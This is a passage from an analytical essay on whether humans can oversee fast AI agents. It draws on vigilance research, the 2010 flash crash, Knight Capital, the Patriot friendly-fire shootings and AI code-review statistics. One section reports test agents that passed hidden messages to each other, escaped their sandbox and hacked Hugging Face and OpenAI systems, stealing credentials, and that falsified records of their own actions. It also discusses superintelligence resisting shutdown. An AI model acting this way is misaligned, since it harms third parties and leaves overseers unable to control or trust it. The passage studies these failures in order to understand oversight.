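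Money can solve this problem, unlike a gap in serial speed, but the expense would use up much of what the company saved by using agents. The company could also check a random sample, though how well that works depends on the kind of error. If a fault affects one action in 20, a lone reviewer who checks 60 random actions in an hour has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If one agent makes a single disastrous mistake, the chance that the sample misses it is 99.4 per cent. Random checks are therefore nearly useless against rare catastrophic errors, which matter most in the argument for a ban.

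Reviewers do better if something directs them to the doubtful cases, but this may only modestly reduce the amount they have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares two systems whose accuracy on their own differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 29.6 per cent of one system's work and 39.2 per cent of the other's. At those rates, the company with 1,000 agents would need about 50 to 65 reviewers at a time, and nearly a quarter of the work would still be unreliable.

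When agents have to request permission, reviewers make worse judgements if the requests come too often or under time pressure, according to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026). A reviewer may then spend a few seconds on each action instead of the minute allowed, which would raise the reviewer's share above 0.6 per cent without catching many more errors.

### Why watching a machine is hard

Psychologists and engineers studied this kind of work long before AI agents existed. The classic paper, Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a person stands by in case it fails. Its central irony is that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people with the parts that nobody knew how to automate, including noticing that the automation has gone wrong and taking over from it.

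People are bad at noticing rare events. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She drew on Norman Mackworth, who found during the Second World War that radar operators detected less the longer they watched (*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*). Attention usually declines within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half the decline in the first 15 (*Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*). Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call this decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though psychologists still disagree about its cause.

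The decline can be modest, however. One study cited in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* found that people detected 15 per cent fewer targets after 30 minutes of a monotonous task. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* adds that the effect does not always appear, and depends on how demanding the task is. Bainbridge's "impossible" was therefore too strong. A bored monitor still catches most of what an alert one would, which is good enough for errors that recur, but not when a single missed error would do serious harm.

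Bainbridge's remedy for inattention was an automatic alarm, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not ensure that they pay attention either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a controller keeps correcting for a slow leak, the readings look normal until the leak is too big to correct.

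Bainbridge anticipated much of the present argument about speed, concluding that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". If a computer decides faster than a person, using more information and more precise criteria, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable in general. And if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear why the human's opinion should win when the two disagree.

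A monitor who notices a problem still has to understand it. Operators who controlled a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information. A system running at 50 times human speed would do 12.5 to 25 hours' worth of human-speed work in those 15 to 30 minutes. People who only monitor also lose their skill at controlling, so a former expert who has spent years watching may have become inexperienced again. Bainbridge observed that experienced operators bring a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot, so that it swings back and forth around the target.

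AI agents add to these difficulties because they produce so much text and because the overseer is often a user trying to get something else done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to these agents. It describes "approval fatigue", in which users who have to approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. It also discusses automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Experienced programmers, for instance, may assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct because it passes its tests. In a controlled study cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose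 a fault.

Mitchell and colleagues blame the design of current systems and recommend adding deliberate points of friction, rotating overseers before they tire, and giving them practice to maintain their skills. These could make people much better at detecting and understanding errors, but a rested and well-trained overseer still reads only a few words a second. Bainbridge also recommended training and simulators, and recognised the same limit. Operators can shut down a process by hand if it can safely wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. For failures that take only seconds, Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever it cost, and that engineers should not build the process if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Bainbridge made this argument about a nuclear reactor in 1983, and it is very close to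 premises 4 and 5 of the argument for a ban.

### Boards, courts and voters

Slow overseers often govern faster agents. A company's directors may meet four times a year, while its managers make decisions every hour. Courts take years to decide a case, and citizens vote every few years. None of these institutions could work if overseers lost control whenever they fell behind on individual decisions. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, wants another, the agent, to act in its interests. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) describes Bostrom's account of controlling a superintelligence in the same terms.

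Principals manage largely by not reviewing each decision. *Reconceptualizing Organizational Control*, by Kreutzer and Walter, describes companies that monitor results and step in if necessary, but let workers choose how they work. Companies also hire people who share their aims, and train other employees to share them. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that sets rules for its drivers and pays them a bonus for meeting a target, rather than steering their lorries itself. The slow chief executive could do all of this. Bypassing the executive would then be ordinary delegation, and might do no harm.

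*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) predicts that as AI speeds up, people will govern it in a similar way, by controlling its objectives, its limits and the procedures for intervening instead of approving every action. The comparison is a good answer to the idea that an overseer must keep up with everything a system does. But these arrangements rely on several things that people take for granted when the agents are human.

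Boards can oversee managers despite meeting rarely, partly because directors think as fast as managers do. If a scandal breaks on Monday, they can meet on Tuesday, ask questions and follow the answers. Between meetings, auditors, rivals and journalists work at the same pace as the managers and may notice problems. If the company ran 50 times faster than its board, more than 12 years of company time would pass between quarterly meetings, and even an emergency meeting the next day would come seven company weeks after the scandal broke. Human auditors would fall behind too. Other AI systems could audit the company at full speed, but only if people had good reason to trust them.

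Courts are slower still, but they work partly because people expect to be judged later. A manager tempted to commit fraud knows that a court can take away money or liberty years afterwards. A distant penalty could also influence a fast AI system, if the system cared about what the court could take away and believed the court could take it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of legal personality, doubts that a superintelligence would meet the second condition. Licensing, liability and sanctions all depend on the state being able to compel obedience, and a superintelligence might predict and neutralise any attempt to restrain it. The same difficulty affects the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI systems should owe people duties like those of a professional adviser, including loyalty and openness about their actions. Human advisers can lose their licence for breaking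 these duties, but an AI system would need to have them built in beforehand, which makes them a form of alignment.

Human agents also tend to do limited damage before anyone can stop them. A bad government may do a great deal of harm in four years, but the country can usually still vote it out. Chin and colleagues note that a society might no longer count as democratic if its elections were too far apart, or if it had to wait until the end of a term to remove a leader who threatened its foundations. A principal can safely be slow only if the agent cannot do something irreversible before the next review.

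Restricting what an agent can reach is the human safeguard that carries over best to AI. A junior employee who cannot sign large cheques cannot bankrupt the company, however quickly they work. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that the main danger lies in how much control a system has over critical infrastructure, not in how intelligent it is. Even a system that could manipulate people would have to get past institutional and technical barriers. People set these limits in advance, so they don't have to keep up with the system for the limits to work. The paper acknowledges that the limits would fail against an agent that got round them before anyone could respond and immediately used its new control.

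## What happened when earlier automation outran its human supervisors?

Stock exchanges and air-defence units have relied for decades on machines that act faster than the people in charge of them. Their accidents are the best historical evidence for premise 3, that some errors become irreversible before people can correct them. A few well-documented cases can support this premise because it is only about some errors, but they are not a representative sample of fast automation, since successful operations don't prompt inquiries.

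### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, when share prices were already falling, an American mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their findings in *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The fund had set a program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size by the fund, carried out partly by hand, had taken more than five hours.

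Heavy trading made the fund's program sell faster. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and promptly resold them, often to one another. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:28 they traded about 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. These trades all counted as volume, so they sped up the program's selling. The E-Mini fell 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an account of the findings in the trade publication FOW.

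At 2:45:28 an automatic stop at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers returned and prices soon began to rise. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with the recovery because it let traders enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports its claim. The pause interrupted a loop in which selling caused more selling. It did not depend on anyone knowing why prices were falling, and five seconds was far too short for anyone to work that out.

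Individual shares fared worse. Many firms had set their programs to shut down if prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data. This was sensible for each firm, but together the shutdowns removed most of the buyers. Sell orders then reached "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as a cent that nobody had expected to trade at. Some shares lost almost their entire value and others rose more than a thousandfold (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018, *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*). The E-Mini pause applied to everyone who traded the contract, but a firm that paused alone left the market running with one fewer buyer. An automatic stop can therefore make matters worse if it covers only part of a connected system.

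After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60 per cent away from those just before the plunge. An investor who had sold at half price therefore got nothing back, and FOW reported that many other bad trades were not cancelled.

The joint report came out on 30 September, nearly five months later, and did not settle what had caused the crash. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) describes the objections of Nanex, a market-data firm, which found that the fund's program had waited for buyers instead of forcing the price down, and had made most of its sales after the market hit bottom. The regulators' own figures partly support this, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by the time of the pause. Correction thus came in an unusual order, with a machine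 acting within minutes, people undoing the worst trades that evening, and people still arguing about the cause years later.

Regulators then extended the automatic stops. The market-wide halt in place in 2010 required a larger fall and was not triggered that day. US exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent they close until the next day. A separate rule pauses trading in any single share that strays too far from its recent price. These rules have not ended flash crashes. Braun and colleagues mention another large one in US shares in February 2018, and one in October 2016 in which the pound lost almost 10 per cent against the dollar. Currencies trade through banks and platforms all over the world, so no single exchange could have paused trading in the pound.

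### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 it was preparing its order router, the software that sends orders to exchanges, for a new trading programme that began on 1 August. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

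Power Peg divided a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until a counter showed that the whole order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg. As a result, on 1 August the eighth server kept sending orders even after the customers' orders were filled. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

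Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". These could have warned them, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in one account, but the account collected positions from several sources, so they could not tell where this one came from. Their monitoring tool gave no alarms, did not display the limits it was supposed to help them watch, and lagged when trading was heavy.

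Knight's staff spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began running Power Peg too. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting after five minutes would have saved about $400 million.

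An automatic stop could have halted the trading much sooner. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold $3.15 billion of others, or about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have tripped almost at once. Knight knew how to build one, because it already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data in the live market, and had responded by fixing only that system. The SEC criticised this habit of preventing only the exact problem that had just occurred. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule.

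Knight's failure only partly supports the argument from speed. A person could have ended it at any moment by disconnecting the router, and the company had neglected simple precautions, such as having a second technician check the servers. Speed mattered because it made ordinary confusion so expensive. A clerk placing one wrong order a minute would have made only 45 mistakes in the 45 minutes before anyone found the cause.

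### Price swings too short for a person to see

Some market crashes and spikes end before a person could intervene. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012 preprint, published in revised form in a journal in 2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted cases where a price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, roughly a dozen per trading day, and some lasted only 25 milliseconds.

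For comparison, the researchers noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in checkmate. In many activities, the fastest that anyone can notice something and physically react is about a second. Johnson and colleagues chose the 1.5-second limit to look beyond typical human reaction times, so any search using it would find only events that people could hardly influence. These reaction times alone therefore do not show that machines caused the events.

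Johnson and colleagues saw evidence of a change in the market's behaviour in how the sizes of the crashes and spikes were distributed. Over longer periods, price movements tend to follow a power law, which means that doubling the size of a movement always makes it rarer by the same factor. Crashes and spikes that lasted more than a second fitted this pattern well. When the researchers included shorter ones, the fit broke down, starting at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They inferred that below these durations the market enters an "all-machine phase", in which people no longer affect the price.

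They explained this with a model in which *N* traders each look at the last *m* price movements and choose a strategy. The model allows 2^(*m*+1) distinct strategies. A program that has to act within milliseconds can't consider much history, so *m* is small. If *m* is 3, there are 16 strategies, so 100 traders would average about six per strategy. Traders who share a strategy buy or sell together, and the resulting price swings grow in proportion to *N*. When there are more strategies than traders, the swings grow only with the square root of *N*.

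Golub and colleagues blamed something simpler for the same kind of event. They examined 5,140 cases from four turbulent months and traced 68 per cent to intermarket sweep orders, which can work through all the offers on one exchange, at worse and worse prices, even when better offers are available elsewhere. These orders were legal because US rules protected only the best price on each exchange. In October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 per cent in under 400 milliseconds during a run of 58 trades, the last 57 of them sweep orders.

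Braun and colleagues found 5,529 events in 2007 and 2008. In about 60 per cent of them, a single order moved the price by at least half a per cent, and a person could have placed that order as easily as a program. Their data recorded times only to the nearest second, a weakness they acknowledged. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) repeated the work on data from 2014 and 2021 with much finer timing, and again found that one jump often accounted for most of the price movement. The gap between buying and selling prices widened before an event began, so the likely cause was a shortage of orders close to the current price. Any trader can create such a shortage by cancelling orders.

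The later studies are more convincing, and they weaken the claim that machines reacting to machines caused most of these events. But nobody could have intervened during a 400-millisecond crash, whether a program or a person set it off. The damage stayed small because most events hit one share and did not spread. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter had almost reversed after a single trade, although about 30 per cent recovered less than a fifth of the price movement even after many trades. According to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, such events became so common that many market participants stopped tracking them.

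### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In air defence, the mistakes killed people. Patriot is an American system whose software detects and classifies approaching objects and can launch missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, a person must approve each launch, which is called having a human "in the loop". In automatic mode, the system fires by itself unless the crew intervenes, so the human is "on the loop". John Hawley is a psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. His 2017 paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes the system as one of the first American weapons with "lethal autonomy" used in combat.

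During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units apparently shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, according to an official summary reported in Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the 11 targets shot down, a "fratricide rate" that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable, though 11 engagements are too few to tell how often the system would err in another war.

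On 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the software of a Patriot missile battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The display showed it heading straight for the crew. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 objects. FlightGlobal reported that they had less than a minute to decide, and they fired. The British Ministry of Defence found that they had followed their rules for self-defence. Caplin (2004), the minister who announced the inquiry's results, listed the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment among several contributory factors.

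This crew could have refused to fire, but a veto helps only when the person holding it has some reason to doubt the machine. The one check the crew had time to make seemed to confirm what the display showed, and if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during a campaign with nine missile engagements. An approaching object was thousands of times more likely to be a friendly aircraft than a missile, and people with an hour to think might have considered this. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic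 missiles had also let operators' skill at tracking aircraft decay.

SpaceNews reported that the board concluded Patriot had too much autonomy and its operators should play a larger part in choosing targets. Greater human involvement would protect friendly aircraft, but each extra check takes time that a crew facing ballistic missiles may not have. The fast automatic procedure suited the heavy missile attack the Army had prepared for, and its speed helped make the nine interceptions possible.

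### Escalation at machine speed

The American aircraft, a Navy Hornet, was lost on 2 April. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons at CNAS, describes the loss in *Army of None* (2018). A false missile track appeared, and officers ordered the launchers to be made ready in case they decided to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as the launchers were ready. People could still veto a launch in principle, but they did not realise that the moment to do so had come.

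Scharre's larger worry is that two countries' autonomous weapons could start fighting each other before either government had decided to. He calls this a flash war, after the flash crash of 2010. One side's system might misread a manoeuvre and fire, the other's would fire back, and both could keep responding as programmed. Commanders might not learn of the fighting until it was too large to dismiss as an accident. The remedies that worked in the stock market would not be available, because no authority could halt both sides and cancel what they had done. Either side might also refuse to pause first, for fear that the other would keep shooting.

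No such war has happened, and governments have strong reasons to keep decisions about escalation in human hands. But one step of such an escalation occurred in Iraq, when a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked another American fighter and the pilot bombed the radar. It went no further, partly because both were on the same side and could work out what had happened.

### From narrow machines to a superintelligence

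The stops that worked, or would have worked, were possible because the machines did so few things. A trading program can do little except place and cancel orders, so an exchange can monitor a price and a broker can monitor the size of a position. A superintelligence could do many different kinds of work, and nobody knows which quantities to monitor to detect that it was going wrong. Pausing must also be safe. A five-second pause does little harm to a market, but if a Patriot battery pauses during an attack, the people it protects may die.

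The exchanges could cancel trades on the evening of the crash because the trades were on their own books and the shares and money had not yet changed hands. Even this remedy had limits, and Knight had to bear its losses. Besides financial errors, a superintelligence could cause errors that people have no comparable way to undo, such as leaking a secret or releasing a virus.

None of these machines resisted correction either. Knight's router did nothing to stay connected to the market, and the trading ended once people cut it off. A misaligned superintelligence might try to prevent a shutdown, because it could not pursue its aims afterwards. Accidents with trading software and radar show how much damage a fast machine can do by mistake, but they are no evidence about whether a superintelligence would resist being shut down. Much of the case for a ban concerns machines that might do harm on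 purpose.

A more intelligent system that understood its task would probably have noticed that it had already filled an order, and might have worked out that an object near a friendly airbase was more likely to be a Tornado than a missile. It could also help investigators, who took nearly five months to explain 20 minutes of trading. Errors like Power Peg's might become rare, though the remaining ones could be harder for people to recognise.

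These markets also bear on whether developers would slow down voluntarily. Traders were still paying for more speed before anyone had brought flash crashes under control, and Golub and colleagues mention a $300 million transatlantic cable meant to save five milliseconds. Stronger trading halts came only after the 2010 crash showed they were needed. Learning that way was tolerable for regulators because the market recovered most of its losses within about 20 minutes.

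## Can people keep up with the AI agents in use now?

AI agents in 2026 do much more varied work than a trading program or an air-defence battery. The best figures on how people oversee them come from software development, where agents write most of the code at some companies.

Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which covers the company's October stock-market filing. Daily code per engineer had risen to more than 45 times its 2024 level. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) calls this a 45-fold rise in productivity, but the figure only measures the amount of code. In the second quarter the multiple was eight, according to The Decoder. If the two figures are comparable, daily code per engineer grew more than fivefold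 in a few months.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, warned that producing eight times as much code does not mean getting eight times as much research done. He estimated that coding agents had at least doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, provided the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. The volume of code matters more for oversight, because a reviewer has to read the wordy code too. If a colleague needed half an hour in 2024 to check what one engineer wrote in a day, checking 45 times as much with the same care would take more than 22 hours.

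### Who reads the code

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it joins the main code. When Anthropic published *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, its code output per engineer had tripled in a year, and it has risen further since. Review had already become a bottleneck, and reviewers only skimmed many pull requests. Only 16 per cent received substantive comments. That rose to 54 per cent after Anthropic had a team of AI agents review nearly every change. Unless the code had got worse, human reviewers had been passing over something worth mentioning in more than a third of changes.

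InfoQ (2026) reported that engineers marked fewer than 1 per cent of the AI reviewers' findings as wrong. This low rate of false alarms doesn't show how many faults the tool misses. *The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an Anthropic analysis of past failures, which found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs involved. The tool leaves the final approval of changes to people. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic admitted that human review now limits how fast the company can work, a point highlighted in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

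Other companies report the same strain. Vaughan cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Teams that use AI heavily merge 98 per cent more pull requests than others, and their review time is 91 per cent higher. These teams may also differ in other ways, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

People also supervise agents while the agents work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks permission before it edits a file or runs a command. Anthropic said in early 2026 that users approve 93 per cent of these requests. Most of the requests may well be harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But reviewing requests and refusing only one in 14 is monotonous, and people are bad at monotonous supervision.

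Many users stop answering the agent's requests for approval. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They had moved from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in, which is a reasonable way to save time if they notice when they need to intervene.

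Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do and left most of those about how to do it to Claude. An agent that uses a forbidden method to reach an approved goal therefore goes wrong in the kind of decision that people mostly leave to it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

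That happened on a large scale at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. The set includes 198 tasks that no model has solved, some of which are probably impossible.

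Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages on a shared service for installing software, and they used the same service to reach the internet. From there they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. About 95 per cent ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

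The times below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet. Around this time, an internal team sees messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff investigate and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over the shared service, and shut it down |
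| 7 July | Hacking tests resume on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract confidential data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own commands on its machines |
| 13 July | The attack ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by unidentified AI agents |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises another alert |
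| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents attacked Hugging Face |

OpenAI first acted to stop the tests just over eight days after the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's machines. The alert of 19 July came 97 per cent of the way through that period. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days, and the alert was about other agents, which were breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

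Those agents kept working while staff investigated. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, they read 956 stored passwords and keys, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. Staff deleted the account about eight hours after the agents made it.

Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to sort through security signals. The agents had spread through several of the company's computer clusters over a weekend, and it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes, even on weekends. The company could rebuild its machines and change its passwords, but it could not undo the copying of private code and data.

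### Why it took so long

The agents were fast compared with human hackers. By OpenAI's account, they went from their first commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. But they were very slow compared with the software in the trading accidents. Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed, Fortune (2026) reported. That is about three actions a minute from hundreds of agents over roughly four days, whereas Knight Capital's router made 1,500 trades a second. People on duty could have stepped in if they had received a clear warning.

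OpenAI believes the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company has an interest in saying this, and it knew what to look for when it checked.

Some steps happened too quickly for any human to respond. Within 26 minutes of the agents first extracting confidential data from Hugging Face, working credentials were on the message board for every other agent to use. OpenAI's new goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Even if the first theft of data had set off an alarm, OpenAI could have met both targets and still been too late to stop the credentials spreading.

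People had noticed trouble three times before that. On 27 June they traced the suspicious activity to agents that were using the shared service as a message board and a route into the network, but decided not to stop the test. On 5 July they found something worse and acted the same day. They repaired the flaw the agents had used, restricted access, and had the tests running again two days later. The managers in charge of incident response had not realized that the agents were working together. Like Knight Capital after its loss in 2011, OpenAI had fixed the exact problem it found. The company now accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

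The delay at OpenAI was therefore mainly a failure of monitoring and judgement. Staff had the power to stop the tests, and for two weeks before the attack they had good reason to. OpenAI's tools for reading its models' written reasoning had mostly covered agents doing internal coding. OpenAI is only now building a way to halt a given type of test across the company.

The number of agents made the incident much harder to understand. Reading the 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take one person almost five working weeks, and many make little sense without the agent's other work. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises to study the messages and about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' work. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

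These assistants wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the assistants had lied to them, but they could not have done a similar investigation in the same time without the assistants. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

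The agents needed correcting because their behaviour was misaligned. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Some also practised falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records that the investigators assessed contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool an automated check on how they had solved the task, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers, so concealment probably does not explain why its staff were delayed.

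Agents that did try to hide from people could cause much longer delays. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of an earlier METR report, counts deception in about 25 of 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour. In five, the agent's actions could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. A closer look might have exposed the others, but a reviewer with 45 times as much code to read has little time for that.

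One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and others derived from it. The warnings in May and June, which involved no visible damage, had led to a much smaller response.

### Reviewers with time to think

Experiments suggest that people would miss many of an AI system's errors even without time pressure. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. The very experienced ones fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent. There were only five of them, so that last figure is rough,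 but expertise evidently gave incomplete protection. The 36 people who oversaw a coding agent in the study mentioned earlier also missed its hidden defects, and they were confident while doing so.

In a 2024 paper, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

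This result is a problem for the idea of keeping a superintelligence safe by letting people overrule it, because it would be better than them at almost everything. If the pattern held, human vetoes would usually make its decisions worse. Vetoes might still be worth having if they occasionally prevented a catastrophe, a benefit that an average over ordinary tasks doesn't measure. Most of these experiments also used much simpler systems than today's agents.

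### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants or banks use to assess borrowers. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, override it, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

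These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate.

Article 14 requires roughly the four stages of correction but sets no time limit for any of them. Oversight measures only have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A regulator could argue that oversight is not effective if the overseer always intervenes too late, but the text leaves that open. Article 14 would not have helped in July, because the Act generally exempts the testing of AI systems before they go on the market.

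In 2022, Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, published a review of 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms look acceptable by putting a person nominally in charge. He proposes that agencies show that an algorithm is suitable, and that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it. His review is a reason to doubt Article 14 but not a test of it, because he was writing before the Act became law. Telling the radiologists about automation bias might have helped them a little, but they still would not have known which suggestions were wrong.

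### Problems that people and tools do catch

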